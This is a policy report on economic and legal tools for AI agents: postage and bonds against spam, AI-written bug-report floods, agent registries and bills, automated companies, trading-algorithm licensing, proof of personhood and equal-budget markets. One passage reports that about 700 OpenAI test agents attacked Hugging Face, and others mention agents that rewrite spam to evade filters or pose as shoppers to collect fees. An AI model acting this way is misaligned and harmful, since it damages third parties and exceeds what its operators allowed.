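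A puzzle wastes electricity and computing time, because solving it gives the recipient nothing. Payments and forfeited bonds transfer money from one person to another, so the only waste is the cost of handling them.

### The price that removes the profit

Mass mailing becomes unprofitable once the charge per message exceeds the average profit from a message, which is the share of recipients who buy multiplied by the profit on each sale. Suppose an agent sends a million offers, one person in 100,000 buys, and each sale earns $50. The ten sales earn $500, or 0.05 cents a message, so a charge of 0.05 cents a message removes the profit.

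If agents tailor each offer to its reader and one person in 1,000 buys, the same number of messages earns $50,000, and the charge has to be 5 cents. Legitimate senders pay it too. Someone who writes to 20 landlords would owe $1, but a tenants' association that writes to 5,000 households would owe $250, with no sales to cover it. The charge favours messages that make money, which are not always the ones people want.

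Some evidence suggests that charges make senders more careful. Sunder, Cronin and colleagues tested postage for email in an experiment, reported in *Markets for Attention*. According to a summary by Loder and colleagues, senders became more selective and sent fewer messages, and a charge that varied with use had more effect than a flat access fee. However, recipients did not treat postage as a sign that a message was worth reading. Back (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, expected spam to become better targeted but not to disappear, since plenty of paper junk mail still arrives despite the cost of printing and postage.

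### Why puzzles failed against spam

In *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard a puzzle would have to be to deter spammers. They estimated that a PC cost a spammer about $1 a day, including electricity and an internet connection, and assumed that the spammer wanted $1 a day in profit. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents an email, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return because much spam advertised goods with high profit margins. At that price, a PC has to send 2,000 emails a day to earn $2, and a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds per email would limit it to that number.

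Spammers would buy fast machines, and a puzzle that limits those machines to 2,000 emails a day would limit slower ones to fewer. Puzzles that depend on memory speed instead of processor speed narrow the gap, but *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam* reports that a slow device still took about four times as long as a fast one. An ordinary user with a slow machine could then send only about 500 emails a day, roughly eight times the 60 or so that an ordinary computer sent, not counting mailing lists.

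Stolen computing makes the problem worse, because a spammer who controls other people's infected computers pays almost nothing for them. A puzzle can then limit the number of messages but cannot make them unprofitable. The infected machines can solve puzzles without their owners noticing. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million machines. Reducing spam to 1% of legitimate email would then require limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, only about four times what an ordinary computer sent. To impose that limit, each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds to solve.

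Many people send far more email than average, or send it all in a short burst. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two limits would have blocked legitimate email from 0.62% and 1.56% of customers if measured by the day, and from 5% and 13% if measured by the hour, because many people switched on their computers just before sending. The puzzles would also have wasted a lot of power, an objection that Shostack + Friends Blog's *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009) discusses. On Laurie and Clayton's figures, a 43-second puzzle for every legitimate email outside mailing lists would have used about 0.9 gigawatts around the clock, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

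The first version of their paper contained a tenfold error. Back (2004), in *Reusable hashcash for spam prevention*, noted that correcting it made puzzles look more effective against spammers who pay for their own machines, but the argument about hijacked machines still stood. According to an article on CircleID, an internet-policy site, Dwork agreed that hijacked machines had made puzzles unusable.

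Agents make computational puzzles even less promising. If a PC costs $1 a day, a puzzle equivalent to a 5-cent charge would take it 72 minutes per message. An operator with fast or stolen processors could do the work far more cheaply than someone with an old phone.

### Charging some senders more than others

Back replied that Laurie and Clayton had assumed senders would solve a puzzle for every email. If senders had to solve one only when they wrote to somebody new, the puzzle could be much harder without bothering them. Back conceded that this would not help online shops, which write to new customers all the time. Laurie (2004) answered in the same discussion that such schemes might change the calculation but would add many complications.

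Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring puzzles only for suspected spam. Liu's *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* proposes giving every new sender a hard puzzle, then an easier one after a few legitimate emails, and returning to the hard puzzle whenever a filter detects spam. In Liu's simulation, legitimate senders spent an average of 52 seconds on each email and spammers spent 349, which is about as much work as Laurie and Clayton required.

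In the simulation, the filter was right 99% of the time, and a filter that accurate could delete most spam on its own. According to the cryptocurrency site Nakamoto, large email providers controlled most spam with machine learning and records of senders' behaviour, which removed the need for Hashcash. Filters may be less reliable against agents that rewrite a message until it gets through. Even in 2004, internet providers reported that spammers adapted to new filters in as little as two hours.

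### What bonds could add to filters

Loder and colleagues compare bonds with a perfect filter, which blocks every message the recipient would rather not read. Suppose an offer is worth 50 cents to the sender and takes 10 cents' worth of the recipient's time. The filter blocks it, although both would be better off if the recipient read it and kept a 20-cent bond. A flat tax is cruder because it is the same for every recipient and also applies to messages between friends.

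However, recipients have a reason to demand too large a bond. In the simplest version of the model, they keep every bond. Let *s* be the most a message can be worth to its sender, with every value from zero to *s* equally likely, and let *d* be the recipient's average loss from reading one. If sending is otherwise free, the recipient gains most from a bond of (*s* + *d*)/2, but a bond of *d* produces the largest total gain for sender and recipient combined. For *s* = 20 cents and *d* = 4 cents, those bonds are 12 cents and 4 cents. The table gives average gains, in cents, per potential message.

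| Bond | Messages sent | Sender's gain | Recipient's gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| 4 | 80% | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 40% | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |

The 12-cent bond helps the recipient, but the total benefit is lower than with no bond. Loder and colleagues give several reasons recipients might be less greedy. Returning a bond shows interest in further contact, and a reputation for returning bonds attracts senders who cannot afford to lose one. Recipients who compete for the same senders also have to keep their bonds low. These arguments are theoretical, and people may find it hard to choose a good price.

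Lim (2008) warns in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam* that hijacked machines could also defeat bonds. If a hijacker can spend the owner's money, the owner pays for the spam. But people notice missing money sooner than missing computing time, and a spending limit on the owner's wallet would cap the loss.

Another obstacle is the number of payments that bonds would require. Levine (2008), in *Attention Bonds*, noted that PayPal handled only about 500,000 payments a day. Machines can now pay each other more cheaply, but all x402 payments so far add up to a tiny fraction of the estimated 72 billion emails sent each day in 2004. Bonds would be practical only if most messages did not need one.

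### Floods of AI-written bug reports

Many software projects pay a bounty to people who report security flaws. Language models have made it easy to write a plausible report, but somebody still has to check it. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. His *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) reports that curl received about two security reports a week in the first half of 2025. About 20% were AI-generated junk, and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. In a May post that Willison (2025) reproduces, Stenberg announced that curl would ask reporters whether they had used AI and ban those who sent junk. He added that the project would charge them for the wasted time if it could.

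Curl removed the reward instead, ending its bounty in early 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), junk reports were no longer a problem by April. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all showed signs of AI use, but 15 to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities. Ending a bounty is similar to imposing a charge because it removes the profit from sending weak reports. It probably helped, but AI tools also improved during those months, so the rise in quality may have had little to do with the bounty.

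Other organisations restricted access or raised their standards:

- Firefox raised its requirements for quality and novelty in March 2026, as its *Bug Bounty Program Updates 2026* explains.
- GitHub split its programme into a public and a private scheme in July, according to Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.
- Google suspended most new reports to its open-source programme in October because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, as Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, describes.
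- HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounties for other companies, adopted new tools to sort submissions, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

Closing a programme turns away good reports as well as bad ones. Cohen, in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, proposes a deposit of about $100 that the project would return for any honest attempt. If the bounty is $1,000 and the project keeps the deposit from every invalid report, a report with a 1% chance of being valid loses $89 on average, while one with a 20% chance gains $120. But Google's programme paid up to $31,337, and for that reward even a report with a 0.4% chance would be worth sending, so the deposit would have to rise with the reward the reporter claims.

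Deposits would not solve curl's newer problem, a shortage of people to fix bugs, because most reports are now good enough to earn a refund. Similarly, Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that HackerOne stopped taking submissions to the bounty programme because AI was finding flaws faster than the recipients could assess and fix them.

### Charging crawlers

Websites have a related problem with crawlers, programs that download pages in bulk, often for AI companies. Some sites use a free program called Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before showing the page. Human visitors will not wait long, so the puzzle has to be short. At Laurie and Clayton's price of $1 a day for a PC, solving a one-second puzzle for each of a million pages costs about $12. The puzzles may stop a crawler that cannot solve them, but $12 is a small expense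 for a company that wants the pages.

In July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, began testing pay-per-crawl, which lets site owners charge crawlers money for access. The owner sets a price, and a crawler that does not agree to pay gets an error message instead of the page. The owner receives the money and can charge far more than a second of computing costs. However, the system has to recognise crawlers, because one that passes for a human visitor pays nothing.

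### Poor senders, known contacts and recipients who profit

Levine objects that a two-dollar bond could take much of the weekly spending money of someone in an internet café in Ghana or Nepal, who may not even have a bank account. A refund does not help people who cannot raise the deposit. A job seeker who sends messages to 50 employers at $2 each needs $100 at once. A free allowance would help, but only with proof of personhood to stop spammers from collecting thousands of allowances. A charge is especially hard to defend for public comments on a proposed law, since officials should hear from people who cannot pay.

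Exempting known contacts from puzzles spares ordinary users most of the computation. In Liu's simulations, puzzles still worked when known contacts were exempt and strangers had to compute for more than 400 seconds. But a spammer who can forge a friend's address avoids the puzzle, so the exemption requires a reliable way to verify senders. Back also warned against exempting senders automatically after one puzzle, because spammers could solve one and then write freely, and preferred to wait until the recipient did something positive, such as replying. That safeguard fails if the recipient's agent answers every message.

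Payments also give some recipients a reason to attract mail they do not want. Levine expected scammers to trick people into writing to them and keep the money. Cohen admits that a fraudster could advertise a bug bounty on fake software full of holes and keep the deposits. One operator could use agents to pose as 10,000 shoppers looking for a beach hotel. If a hotel's agent paid 5 cents to contact each one, the operator would collect $500.

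Loder and colleagues discuss giving forfeited bonds to charity, which would remove this incentive. It would also remove the payment that makes an unwanted offer worth reading, which is the main advantage of bonds over a good filter. This matters little for bug reports, because the project wants to discourage junk and doesn't need to earn money from it.

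## What would registering or licensing agents achieve?

Deposits and free allowances both require a reliable link between an account and a person. Without one, a deposit can't deter misconduct because nobody knows whose deposit to keep, and one person can collect a free allowance repeatedly. Lawmakers in the United States and Argentina are considering rules that would create such links for AI agents. The nearest precedent is in financial markets, where the EU has required trading firms to identify their algorithms since 2018.

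### Identification, registration, licensing and bonding

Identification gives an agent a name or number, so that a hotel can tell whether the agent booking today is the one that cancelled yesterday. Registration adds a record, kept by a third party, of who is responsible for the agent. Licensing requires the agent to have an authority's permission to act, which the authority can withdraw. Bonding requires a deposit that the principal loses if the agent misbehaves.

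Registration gives an injured party someone to sue, which makes existing contract and fraud law usable. A bond works even if the principal has no other money the injured party can collect, but its size is hard to set. Suppose an agent gains $100 each time it cheats, and each attempt has a 1 in 20 chance of discovery. On average it cheats 20 times before it is caught, for a gain of $2,000, so a bond above $2,000 removes the expected profit. But an agent that cheats 1,000 sellers before the first complaint arrives gains $100,000. The bond therefore has to grow with the amount of business an agent can do before anyone notices the cheating.

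### From a damaged guesthouse to the principal

Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose a design for agent IDs that came out of a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. The design has not been tried.

A principal registers an agent with a third-party registry and receives a pairwise pseudonymous identifier. Like a car's number plate, it shows that someone is responsible without showing who. In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each counterparty sees a different identifier for the same agent, so two hotels cannot track a customer by pooling their records.

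The registry also holds an agent profile with the principal's name, what the agent may do and who authorised it. The profile includes an "agent bill of materials" that lists the underlying model, its test results and its provider. Other fields depend on the industry. A counterparty can ignore all this, check only that an identifier exists, or ask for particular parts of the profile. A neutral third party can hold the most sensitive data and release it only if the agent has caused harm, and only through due process of law.

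Suppose an agent reserves all eight rooms of a guesthouse for a festival weekend and promises payment on arrival. Nobody comes, and the guesthouse loses $4,000. The details here are invented, but the tracing would go roughly as follows:

1. Before accepting the booking, the guesthouse's software confirms that the identifier is valid. Because the booking is large, it also checks the agent's authority, which extends to $5,000.
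2. After the weekend, the guesthouse sends the registry the identifier and the signed booking. The registry does not hand over a name at this stage, since the guesthouse could be lying.
3. The guesthouse applies to a court, which examines the evidence and orders the holder of the data to release the principal's name and address.
4. The guesthouse claims $4,000 from the principal, a tour company. The company can hardly argue that the agent exceeded its authority, because its own entry in the registry allowed $5,000.

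The third step is too expensive for small losses. If an application costs $300, it makes sense for a $4,000 claim but not for 30 cents, the average payment through the x402 protocol. An agent could take $300,000 by cheating a million people of 30 cents each, and none of them would have a good reason to go to court. Pairwise identifiers make this worse because each victim sees a different number for the agent, so they cannot tell that they dealt with the same one. Only the registry can match the numbers, so it would need a duty to pool complaints.

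The fourth step fails if the principal is a shell company or a person using a stolen identity. Hadfield and colleagues leave open how thoroughly a registry must check the people who register.

Agent IDs also do little against break-ins. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI reported five days later that the agents were its own. A registry helps mainly where an agent needs the other side's consent. An intruder does not seek consent or show its ID, so a registry would probably not have prevented this attack.

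### Copies, forks and mergers

Agents are harder to register than people because an operator can copy an agent 500 times in a moment. If the original may spend $1,000 and each copy has the same permission, the principal has unintentionally authorised the copies to spend $500,000. The copies could share one limit, but then every seller has to check a live balance before each sale. If each copy needs its own entry, the registry fills with agents that exist for seconds, and an operator can discard any copy that earns a bad reputation.

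After an agent is forked, its copies start to differ. One may receive new instructions or further training, so that the test results in its profile no longer describe it. If two agents with different principals merge their memories and the merged agent breaks a contract, it may be unclear which principal authorised the breach.

Hadfield and colleagues want the system to track each agent's genealogy and permissions, whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. One way is to keep a permanent entry for the principal and issue short-lived credentials under it. An agent with $1,000 to spend could give ten copies $100 each but could not create new authority by copying itself. An agent formed by merging others would need new approval from a named principal. Dividing authority this way works for spending limits but not for a permission such as "may open a bank account", which each copy could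 use in full.

### Agents that never register

A registry has an effect only where the parties that agents deal with check for registration. This is true whether an agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can run without telling a registry, or on a well-known company's model. If banks, cloud providers and large shops all refuse unregistered agents, an operator who wants to deal with them has to register.

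Sellers check who they are dealing with when they stand to lose money. The guesthouse cares who is booking because it gets paid later, but a data service that receives a stablecoin payment before it sends anything has no such reason to care. Voluntary checks therefore protect the parties to a deal better than they protect outsiders. A company that rents out computing power gets paid even if its customer uses it to attack a hospital. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for renting AI chips, opening bank accounts and synthesising biological materials. For chips and biological materials, the seller's own interest is a poor safeguard.

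An unregistered agent can also pretend to be a person by operating an ordinary web browser. To stop it, a shop has to make its human customers prove they are human, which takes time and requires them to give up some privacy.

### Bills in Washington

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner's office released in June, would come closest to a national register of agents in the United States. It would require online platforms with more than 50 million US customers to let people use agents of their choice. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, before the agent could use a platform's interface.

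Under the draft, a provider could register by declaring that it complies with the rules, and the FTC or an approved certifier would evaluate the registration within 180 days. The draft does not require the provider to wait for the result, but the FTC could deregister a provider that broke its duties, much as an authority revokes a licence. Those duties include taking reasonable care, keeping records of what the agent does, and not profiting at the user's expense. Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers.

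Registering providers avoids most of the trouble with copies, since a company stays the same company however many agents it runs. The draft would also address tiny losses by counting each affected user as a separate violation when the FTC sets a fine. Its test of certifiers' independence is weaker, because it excludes a body that gets most of its revenue from any single provider or platform but would pass one funded equally by five agent companies.

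The bill's main gap is liability for mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not say who bears the loss when an authenticated agent acts without authority. Its example is an agent told to book a good hotel in New York that picks one far more expensive than the user expected. The bill also does not deal with agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, so an agent could avoid the registered route.

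Warner introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

The Stop Rogue AI Act would identify agents without creating a public register. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill on 9 September (*Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026). It directs NIST, the US standards agency, to write guidance on how organisations can list every agent on their own systems, verify who built and operates it, and cut off its access. *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. Because each organisation's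 list would be internal, a guesthouse could not use another company's list to look up a stranger's agent.

Senator Josh Hawley prefers to make technology firms liable for their agents' attacks, and he described a forthcoming bill to do so at a hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Liability requires less administration than a register, but a victim still has to find out whose agent did the damage.

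None of these bills had become law at last report, and Sabin notes that AI bills have made little progress in this Congress. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

### Companies run by agents

Another proposal would make the agent's business itself answerable in court by giving it legal personhood, which is the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies already have legal personhood, and it does not imply that the holder is conscious or human.

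Argentina's government wants to replace the country's 1972 companies law with one that permits automated companies. El Cronista reports that current law does not allow companies formed by non-human agents. It quotes Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the plan, who predicts that agents will make up 90% of GDP within ten years and hopes to attract them to Argentina. A country that competes for such companies has a reason to require little of them. In June, senators raised concerns about liability, state control and money laundering (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The Senate committee took the bill up again in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*) and was still hearing from specialists on 19 August (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*). *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción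 Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, a separate text on the website of Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, would allow automated companies and provide for identifying their real owners.

Delaware, where more than a million businesses are registered, has a more cautious plan. According to Government Technology, its secretary of state has said an agent probably could not start an ordinary limited liability company, because the law assumes human involvement at several points. A draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company", managed by an agent and owned by a single member. At first, such companies could operate only in a supervised trial.

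The draft combines all four measures to some degree. A committee has to approve each company, which is licensing. The company then receives a registration number, which it must give to every counterparty along with its owner's name and contact details. The owner must be able to shut the agent down. The company must also hold at least as much cash as the secretary of state requires. This resembles a bond but protects victims less, because nobody sets the money aside for them. Cash that the company has pledged as collateral does not count toward the requirement.

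Two of the draft's rules would make lawsuits easier by presuming that an agent knows whatever it can derive from its training, and that it intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts. A victim would therefore not have to prove what happened inside a neural network. But disputes over the company's transactions would have to go to a single Delaware court, so most guesthouses would have to litigate far from home.

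As with the separate companies in Avi-Yonah and colleagues' tax plan, victims might find little money to claim. If a company holds $50,000 and causes $400,000 of damage, its victims may recover an eighth of their losses. Under the draft, owners are not immune from civil damages, but they have liability protections for the company's authorised transactions. In Fortune (2026), two supporters argue that people also contested the modern corporation when it was new, and that the new form would make agents' conduct traceable. One is the secretary of state, who would run the trial, and the other heads Norm Ai, which leads the partnership to develop it. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* highlights this conflict of interest. Hadfield and colleagues are unconvinced that personhood is necessary, since courts can already hold the people and companies behind an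 agent responsible.

Spotlight Delaware (2026) expected legislators to introduce the bill in 2027. Delaware has barred nonhuman entities from holding nursing or physician licences since April 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### What registration did for trading algorithms

Germany passed a law in 2013 requiring high-frequency trading firms to hold a licence and label the orders their algorithms generate. The EU's MiFID II rules, which took effect in January 2018, extended similar requirements across the bloc. A firm must tell regulators that it uses trading algorithms, test those algorithms, and record which one made each decision. Regulators can ask the firm how a strategy works. Because the licence belongs to the firm, a new version of its software needs a label but not a new licence.

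These rules made Citigroup accountable for a trading error in 2022 but did not prevent it. A trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and accidentally created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked part of it, but an algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest, and prices fell across Europe. Regulators knew which firm was responsible, and British authorities fined it £61.6 million in 2024. Germany's regulator fined a Frankfurt subsidiary about €13 million.

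There is little evidence on wider effects. A 2021 review by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, found no fundamental problems with the regime, but such a review cannot show what would have happened without the regime. The German law that introduced licensing also introduced fees for excessive orders, so the effect of licensing is hard to isolate.

The United States considered a stricter version and abandoned it. Under Regulation AT, which the futures regulator (the CFTC) proposed in 2015, many firms that trade with their own money would have had to register, and officials could have inspected their source code without a subpoena. Firms objected that a leak would expose their most valuable secrets. A revised version in 2016 narrowed both requirements, but the CFTC withdrew the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead. In 2017, the US securities industry's own regulator,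 FINRA, began requiring people who design trading algorithms or supervise their development to pass an examination.

Trading rules are easier to enforce than rules for shopping agents would be, because every trade must go through an exchange or a broker. Registration can also cover ordinary online services. Since 2022, China has required companies to file details of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. But these filings describe a company's system and do not help a seller identify the agent that placed an order.

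### Proving that an account belongs to one person

A register of principals can still contain invented people. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this, ideally without revealing who anyone is.

The best-known biometric system is World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A device photographs a person's eyes, and software turns the pattern of each iris into a code. The software then compares that code with the codes of everyone already enrolled. If there is no match, the person receives a credential. A cryptographic proof later shows a website that its visitor holds a valid credential without revealing whose it is.

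As more people enroll, the system more often mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled. If the iris codes of two strangers match once in a trillion comparisons, a system with a billion people enrolled wrongly turns away about one newcomer in a thousand. A more serious problem is that people can sell their credentials. In 2023, news outlets reported that people in countries such as Cambodia were selling theirs to buyers in China for as little as $30. The privacy risk is also unusual, because people can't replace an iris after a leak as they would a password. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting scans in 2024, and a Kenyan court ordered it to delete Kenyans' data in 2025.

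In systems based on a social graph, people instead vouch for others they know. Software starts with a few accounts known to be real and spreads trust along the links between accounts for a limited number of steps. Suppose an attacker creates 10,000 accounts that all vouch for each other but persuades only ten real people to vouch for any of them. All the trust that reaches the false accounts must pass through those ten links, so each false account gets very little.

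This protection depends on people being careful about whom they vouch for. In a 2011 experiment, researchers at the University of British Columbia ran 102 false accounts on Facebook, and up to 80% of users accepted a friend request from a false account when they shared enough friends with it. AI agents that can hold long conversations should do at least as well. Real people with few contacts, such as recent migrants, can also look like false accounts. The system needs no body scans, but it requires a map of who knows whom, which may reveal a person's religion or politics.

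Neither method shows how an agent behaves. One person can run a thousand agents, so proof of personhood helps only where a rule applies per person, as with an allowance or a vote.

### Surveillance, entry costs and borrowed identities

Pseudonyms hide a traveller from hotels but not from the registry. If every hotel asks the registry to confirm an identifier, the registry learns where and when the traveller is booking. Hotels could avoid this by checking signed credentials on their own computers, but they might then accept a credential that the registry had recently cancelled. The system could require live checks with the registry only for large transactions, where an outdated credential does the most harm.

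If certification costs $50,000, a provider with a million customers pays 5 cents per customer, while one with 100 customers pays $500 per customer. Warner's draft would also treat people who run an agent only for personal use as providers, so they would have to register and exercise the care of a prudent person. Self-declaration keeps the initial cost down but makes lying easy.

Strict rules create a market for borrowed identities. If banned operators will pay $200 to use a registered name, some people will rent theirs out, as the trade in World credentials suggests. Making the registered person liable discourages those with something to lose, but the people most willing to rent out their names often have little that a victim could recover. Requiring a bond helps because the operator has to put up the money before trading.

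These costs make a general licence for shopping agents hard to justify at present, because most purchases are small and sellers can protect themselves by taking payment first. Registration is much easier to justify for bank accounts, large commitments on credit, and rented computing power, where a single bad transaction can do serious damage and providers often check their customers already.

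## Can agents bid for people who start with equal budgets?

Once a register can tie each account to one person, an operator can give everyone the same budget of an artificial currency and let their agents bid with it. Tomašev and colleagues propose this for resources that agents share, such as computing power, private datasets and places at the front of a queue. The idea is still a proposal for AI agents, but a business school and a network of food banks have run similar markets with human bidders for years. Economists call such markets pseudo-markets because the currency has no value outside them.

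### Dworkin's island

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described the idea in 1981 with a story about shipwreck survivors who divide up an uninhabited island. Each survivor gets the same number of clamshells to spend. An auctioneer puts everything on the island up for sale and adjusts the prices until all of it sells. The result has to pass what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own.

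Giving everyone an identical share of everything would also pass, but it would leave people with things they don't want. In an auction, people choose their own bundles, and each pays more for an item than anyone else would. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that this matters to Dworkin because the price of a share then reflects what other people lose by going without it.

Equal budgets pass the envy test because if two people face the same prices and have the same amount to spend, each could have bought the other's bundle and chose not to. In 1974 the economist Hal Varian combined this argument with the first welfare theorem to show that the outcome, called a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, is Pareto efficient as well as free of envy. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser extended the idea in 1979 to jobs and other positions that only one person can hold.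 There, people spend their budgets on chances, such as a 30% chance of getting a particular post.

### A market with two buyers

Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and one unit of compute and one unit of data are for sale. Both goods can be divided. Ana values the whole unit of compute at 80 and the data at 20, while Ben values them at 60 and 40.

Prices settle at 120 credits for the compute and 80 for the data. At those prices, Ana gets 0.67 points of value per credit from compute and 0.25 from data, so she spends all 100 of her credits on compute. She gets five-sixths of it, worth 66.7 points to her. Ben gets 0.5 points per credit from either good, so he is willing to buy the data and the remaining sixth of the compute, worth 50 points to him. Ana would value Ben's bundle at 33.3 points, and Ben would value Ana's at exactly 50, so neither envies the other. Splitting both goods in half would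 have given each of them 50 points, so the market makes Ana better off and leaves Ben no worse off.

Now Ana registers a second, invented person and collects another 100 credits. Prices rise to 200 for the compute and 100 for the data. Ana buys all the compute, which is worth 80 to her. Ben is left with the data, which is worth 40 to him, but he would rather have the compute, which he values at 60. Proof of personhood is meant to prevent this kind of Sybil attack.

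### Goods that cannot be divided

When goods are indivisible, there may be no prices at which demand matches supply. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and both want the only evening slot on a supercomputer. Both can afford it at any price up to 100 credits and neither can above that, so no price leaves exactly one buyer.

In 2011, the economist Eric Budish published a fix that makes the budgets slightly and randomly unequal. If Ana has 100 credits and Ben has 101, then at a price of 100.5 only Ben can afford the slot. Ana may envy him, but she still has all her credits to spend on other slots. *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* (2013) attributes the method's fairness to the fact that people who miss out on one popular item have more to spend on the rest. Budish proved that there are always prices at which the market nearly clears and envy is "bounded by a single good",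 meaning that if Ana envies Ben's bundle, removing one item from it would end her envy.

"Nearly clears" means that some set of prices keeps the sum of the squared differences between demand and supply for each item at or below *kM*/2, where *M* is the number of kinds of item and *k* is the most items anyone receives. For a school with 300 courses whose students take at most eight, the limit is 1,200, which would allow every course to be two seats over or under. The limit does not depend on how many seats each course has, so the errors matter less in larger markets.

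In *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives in Combinatorial Assignment*, Nguyen, Teytelboym and Vardi (2025) make the budgets random in a different way. Each person uses their tokens to buy the best lottery over bundles that they can afford. With suitable budgets, the method is fair before the draw, and envy after the draw is still limited to one good.

### Course Match at Wharton

The Wharton business school has used Budish's method since 2013 to assign about 1,700 students to as many as 350 courses. Budish, Cachon and colleagues designed the system and describe it in *Course Match* (2017). Students rate each course from 0 to 100 instead of bidding, and can add or subtract points for pairs of courses that go well or badly together. Software then finds the prices and buys each student the best timetable their budget allows.

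Second-year students each get 5,000 tokens plus a random extra of at most 80, and first-year students get less. The search for prices has three stages:

1. Seven servers spend 48 hours looking for prices at which demand is close to the number of seats. In spring 2014 this meant solving 4.5 billion small optimisation problems.
2. The software raises the prices of overfull courses until every class fits in its room.
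3. Each student gets 10% more to spend, but only on courses that still have empty seats.

In that spring's final run, the popular seats left empty were worth 0.07% of the value of all seats. Under the old system, students bid artificial money in an auction over several rounds. The table compares the two systems for second-year students in the autumn term.

| | Auction, 2012 | Course Match, 2013 |
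|---|---|---|
| Got none of the 20 most expensive courses | 32% | 13% |
| Got one or two of them | 63% | 86% |
| Got three or more | 5% | 0% |
| Gini index of the total price of each student's courses | 0.36 | 0.22 |

The comparison is between different students in different years, and a student who got low-priced courses may have wanted those. But surveys also found large gains in satisfaction and perceived fairness, and *Undergraduate Course Allocation* (2024) reports that several business schools have since replaced bidding with this method.

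### Food banks that bid for truckloads

Feeding America, a charity, distributes about 300 million pounds of donated food a year to some 210 regional food banks. Until 2005 it offered each load to the food bank at the head of a queue and gave that food bank four to six hours to answer. It offered potatoes to the Idaho food bank, which already had a warehouse full of them. Prendergast helped design the auction that replaced the queue and describes it in *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (2017).

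Food banks bid with an artificial currency called shares. Each gets shares roughly in proportion to the number of poor people in its area, so budgets are closer to equal per poor person than per food bank. About 50 truckloads come up for auction each weekday, in two rounds of sealed bids. At midnight the system redistributes the shares spent that day among all the food banks according to need. Food banks can also bid negative amounts to receive shares for taking a load that nobody wants.

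The prices revealed preferences that the charity could not have guessed. A pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce, because most food banks already had plenty of produce. Food banks with ample supplies bought small amounts of expensive food and left many of their shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else. Those that favoured cheaper food got 66% more of it than under the queue, and 10% more of the expensive food.

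Total supply also grew by over 50 million pounds in the first year, but only part of that increase was clearly due to the auction. About 12 million pounds a year came from food banks selling their surplus to each other, which the queue did not allow. The system was still holding auctions twice a day in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

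### Agents that learn what people want

In laboratory tests, Wharton students made little use of the rating form's features for pairs of courses, and some made errors in filling it out. Language models could help by turning a student's description of their preferences, in ordinary language, into ratings.

*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated students. Each student described their preferences in one paragraph, such as wanting free Fridays and morning laboratories. A language model then answered questions about which of two timetables that student would prefer, and a second program used the answers to correct the student's original ratings. The resulting timetables were worth 19.3% more to the students than timetables based on the original ratings alone. Asking students 20 such questions directly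 raised the value by 14.2%.

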